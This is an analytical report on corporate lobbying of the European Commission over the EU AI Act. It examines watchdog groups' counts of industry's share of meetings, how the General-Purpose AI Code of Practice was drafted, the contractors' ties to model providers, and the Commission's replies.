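# Industry's share of European Commission meetings on AI: the watchdogs' counts and the Commission's defence

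## Who counts the Commission's meetings, and from what records?

Since December 2014 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, has published a list of its most senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. Campaign groups that analysed the list found that most meetings on artificial intelligence were with companies and trade associations (87% in 2023, by one count), and they argue that this access weakened the EU's rules on AI. The Commission answers that its consultations were open and that it favoured nobody. How reliable a figure like 87% is depends on which officials had to report their meetings and how the campaign groups sorted the entries.

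The Commission is involved in an EU law from start to finish. It drafts the proposal, and the EU treaties require it to consult widely first. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers, each decide what changes they want. Their negotiators then settle the final text with the Commission in closed talks called trilogues. Officially the Commission is a neutral mediator in these talks, but lobbyists seem to see it as more than that. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reports that meetings with the Commission on AI peaked in June and July 2023, just after Parliament had fixed its position. Once a law is in force, the Commission writes much of the detail that companies have to follow.

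The AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, went through all of these stages. Two commissioners, Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton, presented the proposal in April 2021, according to PYMNTS. The launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 drew attention to general-purpose AI models, which can be put to many different uses. The trilogues ran through the second half of 2023, and the negotiators reached a deal that December in a 36-hour session, described in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The EU adopted the Act in 2024. Drafting began that September on the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act for developers of general-purpose models. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025.

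The counts depend on the Commission's disclosure rules, which it widened on 1 January 2025. The AI Act was negotiated entirely under the older, narrower rules, while drafting of the Code began under those rules and ended under the new ones.

### The groups that count

Corporate Europe Observatory is a research and campaign group in Brussels that works to expose and challenge corporations' privileged access to EU policy making. According to its *Who we are* page, it takes no money from EU institutions or corporations and relies on individual donations and foundation grants. Its 2024 grants included €149,000 from the Adessium Foundation, €129,570 from the Open Society Initiative for Europe, and €70,167 from Reset, a funder whose declared goal is to stop Big Tech companies from profiting off public harm.

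LobbyControl, a German non-profit founded in 2005, does similar work from Cologne. Its *About Us* page puts its 2024 income at about €2.06 million, with four fifths coming from member fees and individual donors and none from public institutions or corporations. With Corporate Europe Observatory, it runs LobbyFacts, a database that lets users search the official lobbying data over time.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl both campaign for limits on corporate lobbying. Soler's *Big tech, banking, energy*, published by Euronews, reports that they want the EU to extend its restrictions on the tobacco industry to other fields, such as climate policy. *Byte by byte* ends by making the same argument about Big Tech. The two groups are therefore parties to the debate about access as well as the main source of numbers for it. They work from official records that anyone can check, but the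 choices they make in sorting those records deserve more scrutiny.

Transparency International EU, the Brussels office of the anti-corruption coalition, runs a rival database called Integrity Watch EU. The office lobbies too, mostly for disclosure and more balanced access. Its funding looks quite different. Its *Who supports us* gives a budget of around €1 million for 2026 and lists current grants that include two from the European Commission, worth about €246,000 together, and one of £92,221 from the Google Charitable Fund.

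### What the official records contain

The counts rest on two sources. The first is the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of organisations that lobby its institutions. *Who really has the EU's ear* (Kergueno, 2026), written for Transparency International EU, reported that the register held 17,269 organisations in late April 2026. Companies and business associations made up 47% and NGOs 27%. Organisations supply their own information, including their budgets, and Dataharvest's training slides, *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), warn that some of it is implausible and that sanctions are weak.

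The Commission calls the register mandatory, while LobbyFacts' *Disclaimer* calls it voluntary. Lobbyists have no general legal duty to register, but since the start of 2025 unregistered organisations cannot meet a commissioner, a member of a commissioner's cabinet (personal staff) or any Commission manager, according to the EU Transparency Register's *Commission adopts new transparency measures* (2024). Members of the European Parliament may still meet unregistered organisations.

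The other source is the Commission's own list of meetings, which is filled in by officials, not lobbyists. Until the end of 2024, commissioners, their cabinets and the directors-general who head the Commission's departments had to publish their meetings, about 400 people in all. The Commission adopted two new decisions on 4 December 2024. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* keeps the duty for commissioners and cabinets, and its preamble justifies such meetings on the grounds that outside views and expertise improve the Commission's decisions. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* extends the duty to everyone with a management post, down to heads of unit. Bion's *Von der Leyen II Commission adopts its internal working rules* reports an estimate by Daniel Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament, that this added 1,100 people. The total is therefore around 1,500.

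The decision for managers defines a meeting as an encounter, arranged by either side, to discuss the making or the implementation of EU policy or law. Within two weeks the department must publish:

- the date and the place,
- the name and function of the manager,
- the name of the organisation,
- the subject,
- minutes with the main points raised, the positions expressed and any conclusions.

The European Commission leaves individual lobbyists' names out of its meeting records. It argues that lobbyists speak for their organisations, and that the register covers organisations rather than individuals.

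The rule exempts spontaneous and purely social encounters, and meetings with national governments, foreign embassies and political parties. It also exempts meetings at which an organisation answers a direct and specific request from the Commission for facts, data or expertise. That last exemption could matter on a subject as technical as AI, but one cannot tell from the published list how much.

The extension changed the totals at once. Kergueno (2025), in *New data, more corporate access*, counted 5,813 meetings between the start of the new Commission in December 2024 and early April 2025, compared with 2,183 over a similar period of the previous Commission. Some of the increase may be extra lobbying, but the obvious cause is that far more officials now report their meetings. EUmatrix's *EU Policy Engagement Index* found that 55 directors-general and deputies, 115 directors and 329 heads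 of unit had published meetings in the first four months, which is probably fewer than half of the managers under the duty. The others may have met no lobbyists, or may have been late in publishing their meetings. A comparison of 2023 with 2025 has to cover the same ranks of official, or wider disclosure will look like a surge in lobbying.

### What the records leave out

The 400 officials who reported before 2025 belonged to a staff of more than 30,000, as LobbyFacts points out, and much of the detailed work on a law happens further down. A freedom-of-information request shows how hard it was to get information about that level while the AI Act was under negotiation. On 25 May 2023, Vranken (2023), in *Meetings on the AI Act*, asked the Commission on behalf of Corporate Europe Observatory for documents on meetings and correspondence since January between outside organisations and three units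 of DG Connect, its digital department. The Commission had 15 working days to reply, extended this to 7 July, missed that date and then wrote that the reply was coming soon. Reminders in August and September did not produce it. Vranken appealed on 27 September, and the Commission also missed the extended deadline for the appeal, 10 November. When a reply with 16 attachments arrived, the trilogues can have had at most a few weeks left.

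The public list would now include meetings with the heads of those units, but still not meetings with the units' ordinary staff.

The list also leaves out letters, emails and phone calls, so a count of meetings misses any lobbying done through them. The Irish Times' *The European Commission does not want you to read this article* describes a year-long effort to obtain what Meta, Google and Amazon had written to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. In one email, from December 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that regulatory delays meant Europeans got AI technology much later than others.

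For the years of the AI Act negotiations, the list gives a subject line for each meeting but does not record what anyone argued. Anyone who wanted minutes had to request them, and in 2023 a journalist did so for more than 100 meetings. The journalist came to believe that the Commission had failed to keep records of 15 of these and complained to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration in the EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's record keeping in relation to meetings* reports that two of the 15 meetings never took place and that the Commission had minutes of six. It had already released the minutes of three of those six to the journalist, and it found the other three only while preparing its answer to the Ombudsman. The Commission had written no minutes for the remaining seven, but it said that preparatory papers and other documents recorded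 their content. The Ombudsman thought this credible and, as the journalist had not responded, closed the case in November 2024.

The European Commission argued that keeping minutes was then an internal recommendation without legal force, and that it held documents on the vast majority of the meetings. The case does not support a charge of systematic failure to keep records, but it does suggest that the official list contains errors in both directions. LobbyFacts warns that some meetings go unpublished, and the official record, from which the journalist took the meetings, apparently included two that never took place.

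Officials have had to publish minutes since January 2025, but the minutes often contain little. Hoedeman (2025), in *Comprehensive notes from recent meetings with industry lobbyists*, found that the minutes of four meetings with a commissioner's cabinet were each between 21 and 39 words long. One example, published in full in the European Commission's *Meeting minutes* (2025), records only that a farm lobby wanted negotiations on a law on new plant-breeding techniques to finish quickly, and that the Commission took note and gave a short update. The Good Lobby's *Meeting minutes charade* (2025) reports that the news outlet Follow the Money found that more detailed minutes exist but stay confidential unless someone requests them.

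Counts of Commission meetings also miss companies' lobbying of national governments, which negotiate EU laws through the Council. Corporate Europe Observatory learned of some of this lobbying only through requests to the Swedish government. Google and Microsoft had sent position papers to member states during the trilogues, and Meta had sent a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles.

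An entry also does not record who asked for the meeting, and the Commission publishes no list of the requests it turned down. A high industry share could therefore mean that officials favoured companies, or that companies asked far more often.

### From a meeting to a percentage

Calculating industry's share requires deciding which meetings on the list were about AI. *Byte by byte* explains its method only for its parallel count of European Parliament meetings, where it searched the subject fields for "AI", "artificial intelligence" and similar phrases in any language. A second request by Hoedeman, covering meetings of one commissioner's cabinet in early 2025, lists an IBM meeting on "Artificial Intelligence, data protection, Digital Fairness Act" and a Meta meeting on "policy priorities". A similar search of the Commission's list would count the IBM meeting in full, however briefly AI came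 up, and miss the Meta meeting even if it was entirely about AI. The Commission's own topic labels would have offered some check, but Kergueno notes that it stopped assigning them in 2024.

The next step is to sort the organisations by type. For its Parliament count, Corporate Europe Observatory used public information to classify each one as industry, trade association, civil society, academia or public body, and left the category blank where it found nothing. Organisations' own labels would be simpler to use but can mislead. Kergueno points out that the World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual gathering of business leaders in Davos, calls itself an NGO.

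The last choice is whether to count meetings or attendances. On 9 October 2025 a head of unit met five seed companies and their trade association together, according to another set of the European Commission's *Meeting minutes* (2025), which makes one meeting or six attendances. Integrity Watch EU splits each meeting by organisation and counts attendances, in order to measure who gets access. Some meetings also appear twice in the official data LobbyFacts uses, perhaps because a commissioner and a cabinet member both reported them.

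Industry's share depends on whether attendances or meetings are counted. In an invented example, an official holds one meeting on AI, with three companies and one NGO. Industry accounts for three of the four attendances, or 75%. If each meeting is instead classified by the majority of its attendees, industry's share is 100%. If the official then holds a second meeting, with one NGO alone, industry's share falls to 60% of attendances and 50% of meetings.

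| Invented case | Industry's share of attendances | Industry's share of meetings (majority decides) |
|---|---|---|
| One meeting: three companies and one NGO | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| The same meeting, plus one with an NGO alone | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |

Counting meetings makes industry look stronger in the first case and weaker in the second, so no standard correction converts a share of meetings into a share of attendances. Kergueno reports that NGOs account for 16% of the Commission's meetings on all subjects, which is best read as a share of attendances. In Corporate Europe Observatory's count of Commission meetings on AI in 2023, the categories add up exactly to the total, so each entry went into a single category. The group doesn't explain in its method note how it classified meetings with participants from more than one category.

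## How large was industry's share of the meetings on AI?

Corporate Europe Observatory published its main count in *Byte by byte* in November 2023, during the trilogues. It found that senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings on AI that year. Companies and trade associations had 84 of these (86.6%), civil society groups had 12, and academics or research institutes had one. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their cabinets, two fewer than all civil society groups combined.

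Corporate Europe Observatory gave the share as 86% in its press release, apparently by dropping the decimal instead of rounding up, so the 86% and 87% figures come from the same count.

### Two counts for one year

Four months later, in an article on the lobbying of European AI start-ups, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) gave a lower figure of 78% for industry's share of the 2023 meetings, without the numbers behind it. A joint press release of 12 March 2024, published by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), wrongly described the 78% as the share of senior officials who had met industry.

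*EU-Lobbyreport 2024*, a German report from LobbyControl (Katzemich, Eschmann and Eberhardt, 2024), puts the number of meetings on AI in 2023 at 120, of which 93 were with companies and their associations and 21 with civil society. Industry's share was therefore 77.5%, which rounds to 78%. LobbyControl credits the data to Corporate Europe Observatory, which collected it through LobbyFacts.

| Meetings on AI in 2023 | Count of November 2023 | Count of March 2024 | Difference |
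|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and trade associations | 84 (86.6%) | 93 (77.5%) | +9 |
| Civil society | 12 (12.4%) | 21 (17.5%) | +9 |
| Others | 1 (1.0%) | 6 (5.0%) | +5 |
| Total | 97 | 120 | +23 |

Neither group seems to have explained the change, but the dates account for most of it. A count published in November cannot cover the whole year, and Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* presents the 86% as a figure for the year so far. The later count could include meetings from the final weeks of the trilogues and any earlier ones that officials were slow to publish.

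Industry had 87% of the first 97 meetings but only nine of the next 23, or 39%. Officials may have seen more civil society groups as the negotiations reached their decisive stage, or Corporate Europe Observatory may have reclassified some entries, but the totals don't show which. Either way, 78% is the better figure for 2023 because it covers the full year.

The drop also shows how sensitive the percentage is when the total is this small. Eleven more meetings with anyone outside industry would have turned 84 of 97 into 84 of 108, which is also 78%. The databases differ by a similar number of meetings. For Google's meetings on all subjects since 2019, Katzemich and colleagues give 125 in a table from Integrity Watch EU and 135 in another from LobbyFacts, though they looked up the two figures within a month of each other.

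### Members of the European Parliament

*Byte by byte* also reports that members of the Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023, 185 of them (67%) with companies and trade associations, up from 56% in 2019–2022. Civil society's share fell from 13% to about 10%. Of the 277 meetings, 225 took place before the Parliament voted on its position in June. The busiest month was March, when the two members leading the negotiations proposed to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. There were 67 meetings that month, including seven with the American Chamber of Commerce and four each with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

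This count also covers only part of the year, as it uses data that Parltrack, a database on the Parliament's work, collected on 12 October 2023. It is probably less complete than the Commission count, too. Kergueno notes that publishing meetings became compulsory for all members only with the reforms that followed the Qatargate corruption scandal, so some of the rise from 56% to 67% could reflect a change in which members reported their meetings. With that reservation, the two part-year counts suggest that the Commission's top officials met a more business-heavy set of lobbyists on AI than members of Parliament did.

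### AI compared with other subjects

Business has most of the Commission's meetings on all subjects combined, so its share of the AI meetings means little without a baseline. The best available baseline is an analysis by the news outlet Table.Media of meetings held by commissioners and their cabinets. Brussels Signal reports that companies and business associations had 62% of these meetings in Ursula von der Leyen's first term as Commission president (2019–2024), and NGOs had 22.2%. Under her predecessor, Jean-Claude Juncker, business had 67.5% and NGOs had 15.9%.

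Table.Media's *Commission* (2024) gives a total of 15,692 meetings for von der Leyen's first term, and Brussels Signal gives 2,747 meetings with NGOs. Those counts put the NGO share at 17.5%, not the reported 22.2%. The reported share fits a total of about 12,400, so Table.Media may have left some meetings out of its percentages, or one of the published numbers may be wrong.

Business's share has risen since then. According to The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission* (2026), Table.Media found that companies had 40% of the meetings with cabinet members in 2025 and trade associations 29%, for a total of 69%. NGOs had 16%. Kergueno also found that NGOs had 16% in the current term, but across a much wider set of 27,523 meetings that includes those of ordinary managers.

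| Meetings | Business | NGOs or civil society | Business meetings for each NGO meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects, 2014–2019 (commissioners and cabinets) | 67.5% | 15.9% | 4.2 |
| All subjects, 2019–2024 (commissioners and cabinets) | 62% | 22.2% | 2.8 |
| AI, 2023, full-year count (senior officials) | 77.5% | 17.5% | 4.4 |
| All subjects, 2025 (cabinets only) | 69% | 16% | 4.3 |

Industry's share of the meetings on AI was about 15 points higher than its 62% share of meetings on all subjects in the same term, a difference of around 19 meetings in a year with 120. Most of the imbalance on AI was therefore the Commission's usual pattern. Industry's extra share came mainly at the expense of everyone other than civil society, such as academics, think tanks and public bodies, who had 5% of the meetings on AI and about 16% of meetings overall. Civil society had 17.5% of the meetings on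 AI, less than five points below the NGOs' share on all subjects. The larger gap is arguably the more surprising one for a technical law. The categories do not match exactly, however, because "civil society" can include groups, such as trade unions, that another count would not list as NGOs.

Industry's share of the meetings on AI looks even less unusual when compared with von der Leyen's meetings on all subjects. Katzemich and colleagues calculate that 78.3% of those meetings were with business and 17.5% with civil society, almost exactly the split on AI.

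The baseline also depends on how business is defined. Katzemich and colleagues report that, during von der Leyen's first term, the Commission met organisations with commercial interests three times as often as those without. That implies business had about 75% of the meetings with these two groups, well above Table.Media's 62% for the same term. Freund (2015), in *Lobby meetings with EU policy-makers dominated by corporate interests*, found that more than 75% of 4,318 meetings in the first months of the Juncker Commission were with corporate lobbyists, compared with Table.Media's 67.5% for Juncker's whole term. If the broader definition best matches Corporate Europe Observatory's categories, AI was barely different from other subjects. Nobody has sorted both sets of meetings by the same rules, so the 15-point gap is a rough estimate and could well be too high.

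### What has been counted since 2023

No comparable share for AI seems to exist for any year after 2023. The closest figure comes from five "reality check" workshops that the Commission held before proposing the Digital Omnibus, its November 2025 package of amendments to the AI Act and other digital laws. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) counts 114 companies among the 138 attendees, or 83%, and nine civil society organisations. However, the package also covered data protection, and attending a workshop is different from having a private meeting.

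Most of the newer numbers are totals rather than shares. Big Tech companies had 146 meetings with high-level Commission staff between January and June 2025, according to AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*. Amazon took part in 43 of them and Apple in 29. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* adds 232 meetings with members of the European Parliament. These meetings covered every subject, not just AI, though Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl named AI the most lobbied topic of the period, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). Big Tech's share of the Commission meetings cannot be calculated without the number that other groups had. Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* quotes the two organisations as saying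 that Big Tech averaged more than one Commission meeting a day, which is consistent with the total of 146 only if one counts working days.

Kergueno's 2025 analysis found that 492 of the first 5,813 meetings of the current Commission mentioned digital policy, including the AI Act. It does not break down the 492 by type of organisation.

The lobbying budgets are also totals. The digital industry declared €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The 2025 figure covers 733 companies and associations (TechCentral.ie, 2025). LobbyControl's 2026 report gives a lower figure, €73 million, because it covers only the sector's 23 biggest spenders. Their declared spending has risen by 58% since 2020.

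Lobbyists declare their budgets in bands such as €100,000 to €199,999, and the 2026 report generally uses the bottom of each band. That lowers the totals, but mistakes can raise them. After the two groups complained about implausible entries in 2025, the register's staff obtained corrections worth €47.7 million across all sectors. Only €2.45 million of that was spending that lobbyists had left out, and the rest was reductions and deleted entries. The groups suspect that much spending is still under-reported.

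No one can work out industry's share of lobbying money either, because since September 2021 organisations that describe themselves as non-commercial have declared their whole budget instead of their lobbying spending.

The most recent large count is from the Financial Times, which matched the Transparency Register with the meeting records of the Commission and the Parliament. *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026), a Swedish report on the analysis, gives 302 meetings for Google since the European election of June 2024, 257 for Apple and 239 for Amazon. No European company had as many. Two environmental groups had more, WWF with 431 and Transport & Environment with 410. Business as a whole had just over 63% of all meetings with registered organisations, but this share covers all subjects, not only AI, and combines the two institutions. It also leaves out some 29,000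 meetings between members of the Parliament and unregistered organisations. The Financial Times found errors and gaps in the records, checked parts of the material by hand, and calls its figures estimates.

*American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) reports a separate analysis by the outlet Emerce, which covered only Commission meetings between 2025 and September 2026. American companies averaged 5.5 meetings each and European companies 2.4. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop general-purpose models, were among the American companies with the most meetings. This suggests that AI companies now meet the Commission regularly, but the analysis doesn't give their share of the meetings on AI.

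### What the percentage cannot measure

A share of meetings counts every recorded meeting equally. In 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met three commissioners in a single day. Each of those meetings counts as much as an NGO's video call with a junior member of a cabinet. Weighting meetings by rank or length might show a larger advantage for big companies, but the records can only be used to weight them by rank, since officials do not have to publish how long a meeting lasted.

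"Industry" is also a broad category, so the 93 industry meetings were not all requests for weaker rules. It includes both Google and Mistral AI, a French start-up that had 22 employees in early 2024. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Mistral met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, within about two months of its founding in April 2023. Grouping these companies together is defensible on the rules for general-purpose models, because Mistral and the American companies both wanted light obligations. On other points, companies had reason to disagree. Google and Microsoft wanted the duties to fall on the businesses that deploy AI systems, while those businesses had an interest in leaving them with the developers. A publisher asking for stricter disclosure of copyrighted training data would count as industry, and so would Meta, which opposed it.

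Trade associations make it harder to see how much access any one company has. Kroet notes that many of the largest tech companies belong to the lobby group Digital Europe, so its meetings serve them as well as its smaller members. Katzemich and colleagues describe the App Association, which presents itself as a voice for small developers but gets more than half of its money from Apple. Counting such bodies as industry is reasonable when measuring business's overall share, but Google's ten meetings exclude any at which an association spoke on its behalf. Some business influence may also be counted in other categories. Amazon, for example, has links to 17 think tanks, which could be classified as research or civil society.

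There is no agreed standard for judging industry's share of meetings, however accurately it is measured. The Commission's working methods for 2019–2024 asked commissioners to ensure a certain balance and representativeness among the people they met, but set no number. Compared with the Transparency Register, where business makes up 47% of organisations and NGOs 27%, business was well over-represented in 2025, with 69% of cabinet meetings. But the register mostly reflects who can afford to lobby or has a reason to, and a group of ten companies could register once or ten times. EUmatrix's index treats meetings with a wide range of groups that have a significant share in the European economy, through jobs, taxes or social support, as a sign that a policy is relevant, which would make a high business share partly a merit.

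Officials may also have practical reasons to meet companies. Katzemich and colleagues, who criticise industry's access, say that the Commission has too few staff for its tasks and often relies on the expertise of the companies it regulates. That could explain a high share of meetings with industry even if officials don't favour what companies want, although the meetings would still give companies more chances to make their case.

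The share depends above all on how many meetings each side requests, which the Commission does not publish. Suppose companies had sent 420 requests to discuss AI and civil society groups had sent 60, and officials had accepted one in five from each. The result would be 84 meetings with companies and 12 with civil society, as in the November 2023 count, even though officials had treated both sides' requests equally. If each side had instead sent 168 requests, the same result would mean that officials had accepted half of the companies' requests and only 7% of civil society's.

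## Did companies get better access to the Code of Practice, and what does the Commission reply?

The drafting of the Code of Practice is a better test of whether officials favoured companies than the 2023 meeting count, because the Commission decided who could take part in the drafting and how. The meeting count could instead reflect companies asking for more meetings.

### The drafting process

The AI Office, a unit within the Commission's digital department, organised the drafting and appointed thirteen independent experts to write the drafts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The process had nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as it stood in March 2025. They had answered an open call in July 2024 and included model providers, businesses that build on those providers' models, industry associations,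 civil society groups, copyright holders and academics.

In each round, the chairs circulated a draft, the working groups discussed it online, and participants had two weeks to comment in writing. There were three drafts before the final text, the second on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025. Representatives of the member states followed the process through a separate board.

Model providers took part in all of this and also had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. The first was on 23 October 2024, and the Commission scheduled the fourth round for the last week of March 2025.

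### The charge of privileged access

At the end of April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, which argues that Big Tech had "structural advantages" from early in the process. The two groups interviewed insiders, some anonymously, and obtained confidential lobby papers. These papers show what the companies wanted, but the claims about access are based on the interviews and a list of companies invited to the provider workshops.

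Fifteen of the companies on that list, nearly half, were American, so the list must have had a little over 30 names. It included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a few European developers such as Mistral AI. According to the two groups, the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations to take part in the drafting. (The Commission's figure of 1,000 presumably includes individual experts.) That left about 350 organisations outside the workshops, and sources told the two groups that these organisations never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them. The Commission wrote that the AI Office was "ensuring transparency into these discussions".

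The other participants met the chairs in working groups and crowded plenaries. They had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool where people vote for the questions they like, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. The groups' sources said the AI Office sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during a meeting. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a fundamental rights organisation, said they could only react to other speakers with emojis.

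Voting on questions is sensible when hundreds of people are on a call, but it favours participants who can organise support. The European Writers' Council found it difficult to do so. Its secretary general, Nicole Pfister Fetz, asked for a full list of the individual participants, did not get one, and instead copied names from the screen and looked them up afterwards.

Participants could apply for a speaking slot, but the deadline could pass before the AI Office had sent out the document under discussion. The Commission's timetable supports the complaint about haste. The third draft came out on a Tuesday, nearly a month late, and the working groups began discussing it the following Monday. Participants had longer with the second draft, but that period included Christmas and New Year. Civil society groups often had one or two people following the entire process, so the short deadlines would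 have been harder for them than for a company with a large policy team.

Those groups had long asked for their own workshop. They got one only after the third draft, and van der Geest said officials told them only minor changes were still possible. Providers had already had three rounds by the time that draft appeared.

Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. It was right about the numbers, as only 30-odd of the nearly 400 organisations were providers. Numbers mattered to some extent, because participants voted on which questions the chairs would hear. But a majority gave the other stakeholders little advantage in meetings where hardly anyone could speak, and the providers also had their own workshops, where they were not outnumbered.

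Most of the named witnesses wanted a stricter Code, which is a reason for some caution about their accounts. The Commission and the AI Office had not answered the two groups' questions by publication.

### The Commission's reply

Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" after the report was published. Regnier said everyone involved had "the same opportunity to engage" and could use "the same channels". He was responding to the charge about the Code, not to the 2023 meeting count.

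The claim about channels does not match the Commission's own description of the process. The Commission writes on its web page that it invited providers to dedicated workshops, in addition to the plenary, because they are the "main addressees of the Code". These workshops were meant to inform each round of drafting. Regnier's statement is true of the plenaries, the working groups and the written comments, but providers also had the workshops.

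| Channel | Model providers | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Plenaries and working groups | Yes | Yes |
| Written comments on each draft | Yes | Yes |
| Workshops for their own group | Four rounds by the end of March 2025 | One for civil society, after the third draft |

Whether the extra channel counts as "structural favouring" depends on whether the Commission had a good reason for it, and the AI Act offers some support. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite all providers of general-purpose models to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society organisations, academics and other stakeholders "may support the process". Neither group has a right to take part, but the wording gives providers the more direct role. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, in which the Commission gave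 providers direct access and included civil society even though it didn't have to.

There is also a practical argument, stronger than any Regnier made, that the people who must comply with a rule know things its drafters need to know. A provider can explain which tests it can run on a model before release, how long they take, and what it can find out about a dataset bought from someone else. An outside expert would struggle to learn this from ten questions on Slido.

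This justifies holding workshops with providers, but not keeping the minutes from everyone else or giving civil society a single workshop when the text was nearly settled. Other people also had relevant knowledge. Authors, for example, can explain what information they would need to check whether AI companies respect their refusals to let their work be used for training. A few more workshops would have taken some of the chairs' time, but the chairs would still have had the providers' expertise. When a company tells the drafters that a test is impractical, it may be giving them technical evidence, a negotiating position or both. Other participants could have challenged such claims if they had known about them.

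So providers did have better access to the drafting, and the Commission would have been on firmer ground defending that than denying it.

The gap in access may have widened towards the end. Participants sent their last comments in late March 2025, and the chairs then worked on the final version in private until July. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, alleged that during this stage the Commission gave a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. That would be more serious than the workshops, which the Commission had at least announced. Nemitz had retired as a Commission director that year and may well have been in a position to know, but the article is an opinion piece and gives no documents or dates to support the claim.

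### The contractors' ties to model providers

The AI Office hired a consortium to help run the process, made up of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. In June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports their argument that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules on general-purpose AI.

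Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had set out the ties in their April report:

- Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and gave it a "Partner of the Year" award at the end of 2024, when work on the Code had begun.
- Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, describes itself as "a key partner" to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies.
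- CEPS counted Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among its corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

The EU's Financial Regulation requires the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its independence. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the two groups consulted, said ties to the industry do not automatically amount to such a conflict. He considered the ties legal but possibly "problematic from a political, democratic or representative point of view", and wanted to know whether the consortium had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. Wavestone declined to say what tasks it performed, and Intellera and CEPS did not respond. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the Commission had not answered the groups' follow-up questions by early June.

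How much the ties matter depends on what the contractors did. Insiders described mostly organisational work, such as communications and collecting questions for meetings, but sources also said that the consortium reviewed or summarised the written comments that went into the drafting. Organisations outside the provider workshops relied mainly on written comments to make a detailed case. A slanted summary could therefore have done serious damage, though the two groups give no example of one.

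The Ombudsman does not seem to have published an outcome for the complaint about the contractors. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that in April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, listed three ongoing inquiries related to AI. They concerned technical standards, the use of AI by experts who assess bids for EU funding, and possible gaps between the AI Act and the Code. None concerned the contractors, so the complaint had either ended by then or not led to an inquiry.

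### The complaint about technical standards

Corporate Europe Observatory made another complaint in July 2025, about the technical standards for high-risk AI systems. The standards belong to a different part of the AI Act from the Code, but the Commission responded with a much fuller defence of industry's role.

The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems and relies on "harmonised standards" for much of the technical detail. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through a joint committee. Once the Commission has approved a standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that a few large companies dominated the committee and that the public could not find out who its experts worked for. It wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on policy.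 Under these rules, the committee would have to publish its experts' affiliations and its minutes, consultants would have to name their clients, and the Commission would have to ensure a better balance of interests.

The European Commission replied in a February 2026 letter signed by Commissioner Henna Virkkunen. It argued that the work requires "highly technical profiles and industry expertise" and that private companies are the main users of the standards, and it called industry's role "central". The same practical argument applies to the provider workshops.

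The Commission rejected the expert-group rules because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would bar companies that develop AI systems from the committee. This is a good objection to that one rule, but Corporate Europe Observatory mostly asked for disclosure, which would exclude nobody. Against disclosure, the Commission argued that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with their own procedures, and that releasing their working papers would harm their commercial interests. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law, but in the Commission's view the ruling does not extend to drafts and minutes, which have no legal effect.

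The Commission also disputed that industry dominates the committee, citing a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of its experts. Outsiders would find this hard to verify because the results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission said it holds no official statistics and can see only which national standards body appointed each expert. The independents could also include consultants with corporate clients, whose names Corporate Europe Observatory wanted published.

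The Commission's evidence on support for other groups is more convincing. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness, and an association for small businesses runs the working group on risk management. The EU gives these two organisations, and two others that represent consumers and environmental interests, a total of about €4.2 million a year for standards work on all subjects. Such funding addresses the staff shortage that civil society groups complained about when the Code was being drafted. The Commission acknowledged that the four organisations still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

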